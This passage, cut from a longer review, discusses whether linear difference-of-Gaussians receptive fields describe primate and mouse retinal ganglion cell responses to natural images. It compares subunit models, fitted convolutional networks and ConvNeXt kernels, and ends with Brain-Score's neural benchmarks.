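Turner and Rieke (2016), in *Synaptic rectification controls nonlinear spatial integration of natural visual inputs*, tested whether subunits matter for natural images. They showed macaque parasol cells a piece of a photograph that covered only the receptive field center, then a uniform disc whose brightness was the average of the piece, weighted by the cell's estimated receptive field. A cell with a linear center should respond to both in the same way.

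On parasol cells mostly responded about equally to the image and the disc, while Off parasol cells responded more strongly to the image. Turner and Rieke measured the difference as (image − disc)/(image + disc), using spike counts. The median was 0 for On cells and 0.12 for Off cells. A value of 0.12 means about 27% more spikes for the image than for the disc.

They also built two models of the Off cells that differed only in whether rectification came before the cell added up its excitatory inputs (the subunit model) or after (the LN model). For spike responses to pieces of a photograph, the LN model explained 57% of the variance and the subunit model 82%, averaged over 13 cells. For the excitatory current entering the cells, the figures were 81% and 92%. The exact size and layout of the subunits made little difference, as long as they were several times smaller than the center.

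This is strong evidence for the mechanism, partly because Turner and Rieke set the size of the subunits from separate measurements with gratings instead of adjusting it to fit the responses to photographs. But the images covered only the receptive field center, so they tested only one of the DoG's two Gaussians. The result also depends on light level, since the Off cells behaved more linearly in dim conditions.

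On cells are harder to explain because fine gratings drove them strongly, which shows that they have subunits, yet they responded to photographs almost as a linear filter would. Turner and Rieke found that the excitatory input to On cells is less sharply rectified, and suspected that inhibition cancels some of the remaining nonlinearity. Yu, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity*, traced part of the effect to the cones, which adjust their own sensitivity to light. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, likewise found that two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina contribute significantly to responses to natural stimuli, so nonlinear processing starts before the bipolar cells.

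Heitman's model failed for both On and Off parasol cells, although Turner and Rieke found that the On cells sum natural images almost linearly. The results are compatible because Heitman's test also involved time, the surround and large changes in brightness. Subunits in the center are probably not the main reason the model failed for On cells.

### A DoG inside each subunit

The most direct test of the DoG itself is in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*. The researchers recorded from the retinas of marmosets (small monkeys) and mice during natural videos that included shifts of gaze, and compared three models:

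- an LN model with a filter estimated from white noise
- an LN model whose filter is a DoG, with separate time courses for center and surround, fitted to flickering gratings
- a subunit model, fitted to the same gratings, in which the cell adds up the rectified outputs of many small, identical DoGs

The DoG model predicted responses to the videos better than the white-noise model did. It also predicted the correlations between neighboring cells more accurately, whereas the white-noise model overestimated them. The researchers think that white noise causes the surround's strength to be underestimated. The surround is therefore an important part of the DoG's value for natural images.

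For some cell types, the subunit model did even better than the DoG, most clearly during the 20% of fixations (the periods between shifts of gaze) for which the two models disagreed most. During those fixations, it outperformed the DoG for On and Off parasol cells in marmosets and for one type of alpha cell, a large ganglion cell, in mice.

| Cells | Animal | How a linear receptive field does on natural images |
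|---|---|---|
| On parasol | macaque | nearly sufficient for images in the center |
| Off parasol | macaque | clearly worse than subunits |
| On and Off parasol | marmoset | worse than subunits |
| Off midget | marmoset | nearly sufficient |
| Sustained On alpha | mouse | worse than subunits |
| Sustained Off alpha | mouse | nearly sufficient |

On parasol cells were more nonlinear than Off parasol cells in marmosets, while the reverse was true in macaques. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a real difference between the species, or differences in light level and in how much of the surround the stimulus covered.

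The good result for Off midget cells matters most for the DoG, since midget cells dominate the center of the primate retina. However, the marmoset recordings came from the periphery, and other recordings show nonlinear subunits in macaque Off midget cells too. A linear receptive field may describe these cells' responses to many images well even if it isn't the mechanism that produces them.

### Networks fitted to ganglion cells

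Subunits followed by a weighted sum form a small convolutional network, so the natural next step is to train a network on the recordings instead of on labeled photographs.

Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted rectifying subunits and their weights to 40 minutes of responses to white noise. These two-stage models already predicted ganglion cell spikes 53% better than LN models did, and their subunits resembled bipolar cells.

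In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) trained three-layer networks to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. The first layer had 8 filters and the second had 16, with a rectifier after each layer. The networks predicted responses to both white noise and natural scenes much better than LN models did, with correlations close to the limit set by the cells' variability. Accuracy improved with depth up to three layers and then leveled off.

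The network overfitted less than the LN model even though it had about 150,000 weights and the LN model had about 4,000, so the larger number of weights doesn't explain its advantage. With 25 minutes of recordings, it predicted new responses better than an LN model fitted to all 60 minutes. It also did better when McIntosh and colleagues trained it on white noise and tested it on natural scenes, so it wasn't just memorizing one kind of stimulus.

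The best networks used filters more than 15 stimulus squares wide. ConvNeXt's kernels are 7×7, but the two sizes aren't directly comparable because a step on each grid covers a different distance in the image.

In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), the same group asked whether the units inside such a network correspond to real cells. They used eight types of unit in each of the first two layers, the smallest number that gave nearly the best predictions. They trained the network only on ganglion cell responses, then compared its inner units with 43 interneurons (cells between the receptors and the ganglion cells) recorded in other salamander retinas. The interneurons included 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells (which carry signals sideways and mostly inhibit) and 10 cells that could have been either.

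For each recorded interneuron, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched the 16 types of unit at every position for the one whose response to white noise correlated best with the recording. These matches were about as close as the best matches between recorded interneurons. Picking the best of many candidates inflates a correlation, but it did so in both comparisons. The result was similar when training started from different random weights. Most of the recorded cells were of the off type, so the test covered only part of the retina's interneurons.

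The first-layer units had center-surround receptive fields, with surrounds that looked systematically stronger than those of the recorded interneurons. A center-surround filter can therefore emerge in a network trained only to predict ganglion cell responses. However, the closest counterparts of these first-layer units seem to be bipolar cells and some amacrine cells, and the network needs two more layers to predict the ganglion cell responses.

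Networks trained on natural scenes also reproduced several effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli. For example, when one flash is missing from a regular series, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at the time of the missing flash. Networks trained on natural scenes reproduced this burst, but those trained on white noise didn't. A model of the retina therefore depends partly on the stimulus used to fit it, which is another reason to be careful with filters estimated from noise.

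### Cells that a static DoG leaves out

Even a good DoG fit describes only some of the retina's output, because many of the mouse's 32 or more ganglion cell types do more than compare a center with a surround.

Direction-selective cells are the clearest example. They fire much more when something moves one way across the receptive field than when it moves the other way. A round filter produces the same sequence of outputs for both directions, because a bar moving left is the mirror image of one moving right. The recordings used in the three-model comparison also included direction-selective cells from mice, and their receptive fields were strongly nonlinear.

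Other recordings show how much cells differ in their responses to ordinary images. *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* describes recordings from several hundred mouse ganglion cells while photographs were briefly flashed. LN models predicted some cells' responses well and others poorly, even though the models' filters included both center and surround. In primates, *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* reports that the time course of the average response to 10,000 photographs, which a static DoG does not model, varied substantially from cell to cell.

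A cell's selectivity may not stay fixed. In *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the salamander work, model ganglion cells switched their preferred direction, orientation, location and sign in less than a tenth of a second. The evidence for this switching comes from analyzing the fitted network. The recordings don't show it directly, so the evidence is weaker than a measurement on the cells would be.

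### What a match with the DoG is worth

A kernel that matches the DoG matches a simplified account of some ganglion cells. That account works well for X cells viewing gratings and for some cell types viewing photographs, but poorly for many others. Babaiee, Lindeberg and their colleagues never used a trained kernel to predict a recorded cell's responses, so their evidence that kernels resemble ganglion cells depends on the kernels' match to the DoG formula.

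One defense of this comparison is that a kernel is linear, so it should be compared with the linear part of a cell. Whatever the cell does afterward would correspond to later steps in the network. This is mostly fair for a claim about shape, since nobody would expect a single 7×7 grid of weights to reproduce rectifying subunits.

One weakness of the defense is that the linear part of a nonlinear cell depends on how you measure it, and white noise and gratings give different results. A kernel's weights are the same whatever image the network receives, so it is unclear which of a cell's possible linear summaries they should match, especially in the strength of the surround.

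The difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) standard may also match a network's kernel to the wrong cell. In the subunit model of marmoset and mouse ganglion cells, each subunit is a DoG, and the ganglion cell combines the subunits with nonnegative weights. A convolutional network built this way would have a center-surround kernel, followed by a rectifier and a kernel that only blurs. The center-surround kernel would correspond to a bipolar cell, and the blurring kernel to the ganglion cell's pooling.

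Most of the kernels in ConvNeXtV2-Tiny matched a plain Gaussian better than they matched Filter 7, but counts of kernel shapes can't show that the network uses this arrangement. That would require evidence that the two kinds of kernel act one after the other on the same signal, with a suitable nonlinear step in between.

The defense fails for claims about function when the cells are strongly nonlinear. A kernel with the same linear filter as an Off parasol cell would give no output for a fine grating that makes the cell fire. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, emphasize this sensitivity to patterns that don't change the overall illumination of the receptive field. Later layers could add the missing response, but then the cell should be compared with the kernel and those layers together.

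### Scores for whole networks

The neural tests in Brain-Score, a public benchmark for comparing networks with the brain, measure how well a network predicts recordings from areas of the visual cortex, instead of matching filters. For each recorded neuron, a program finds the weighted sum of a network layer's units that best predicts the neuron's responses to one set of images. It then tests this weighted sum on other images and corrects the score for noise in the recordings.

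Because the program can combine units freely, a network can score well even if none of its units resembles the neuron. For example, if one unit in a layer blurred the image narrowly and another blurred it broadly, a weighted sum of the two could reproduce the receptive field of a cat X cell, although neither kernel has an opposing surround.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each interneuron with one unit at a time, without fitting new weights. Their test is stricter about individual cells, while a benchmark like Brain-Score measures whether the information needed to predict a neuron is present somewhere in the layer. Kernel shape doesn't determine the result of either test, so a ConvNeXt whose kernels are perfect DoGs could still predict ganglion cells poorly.
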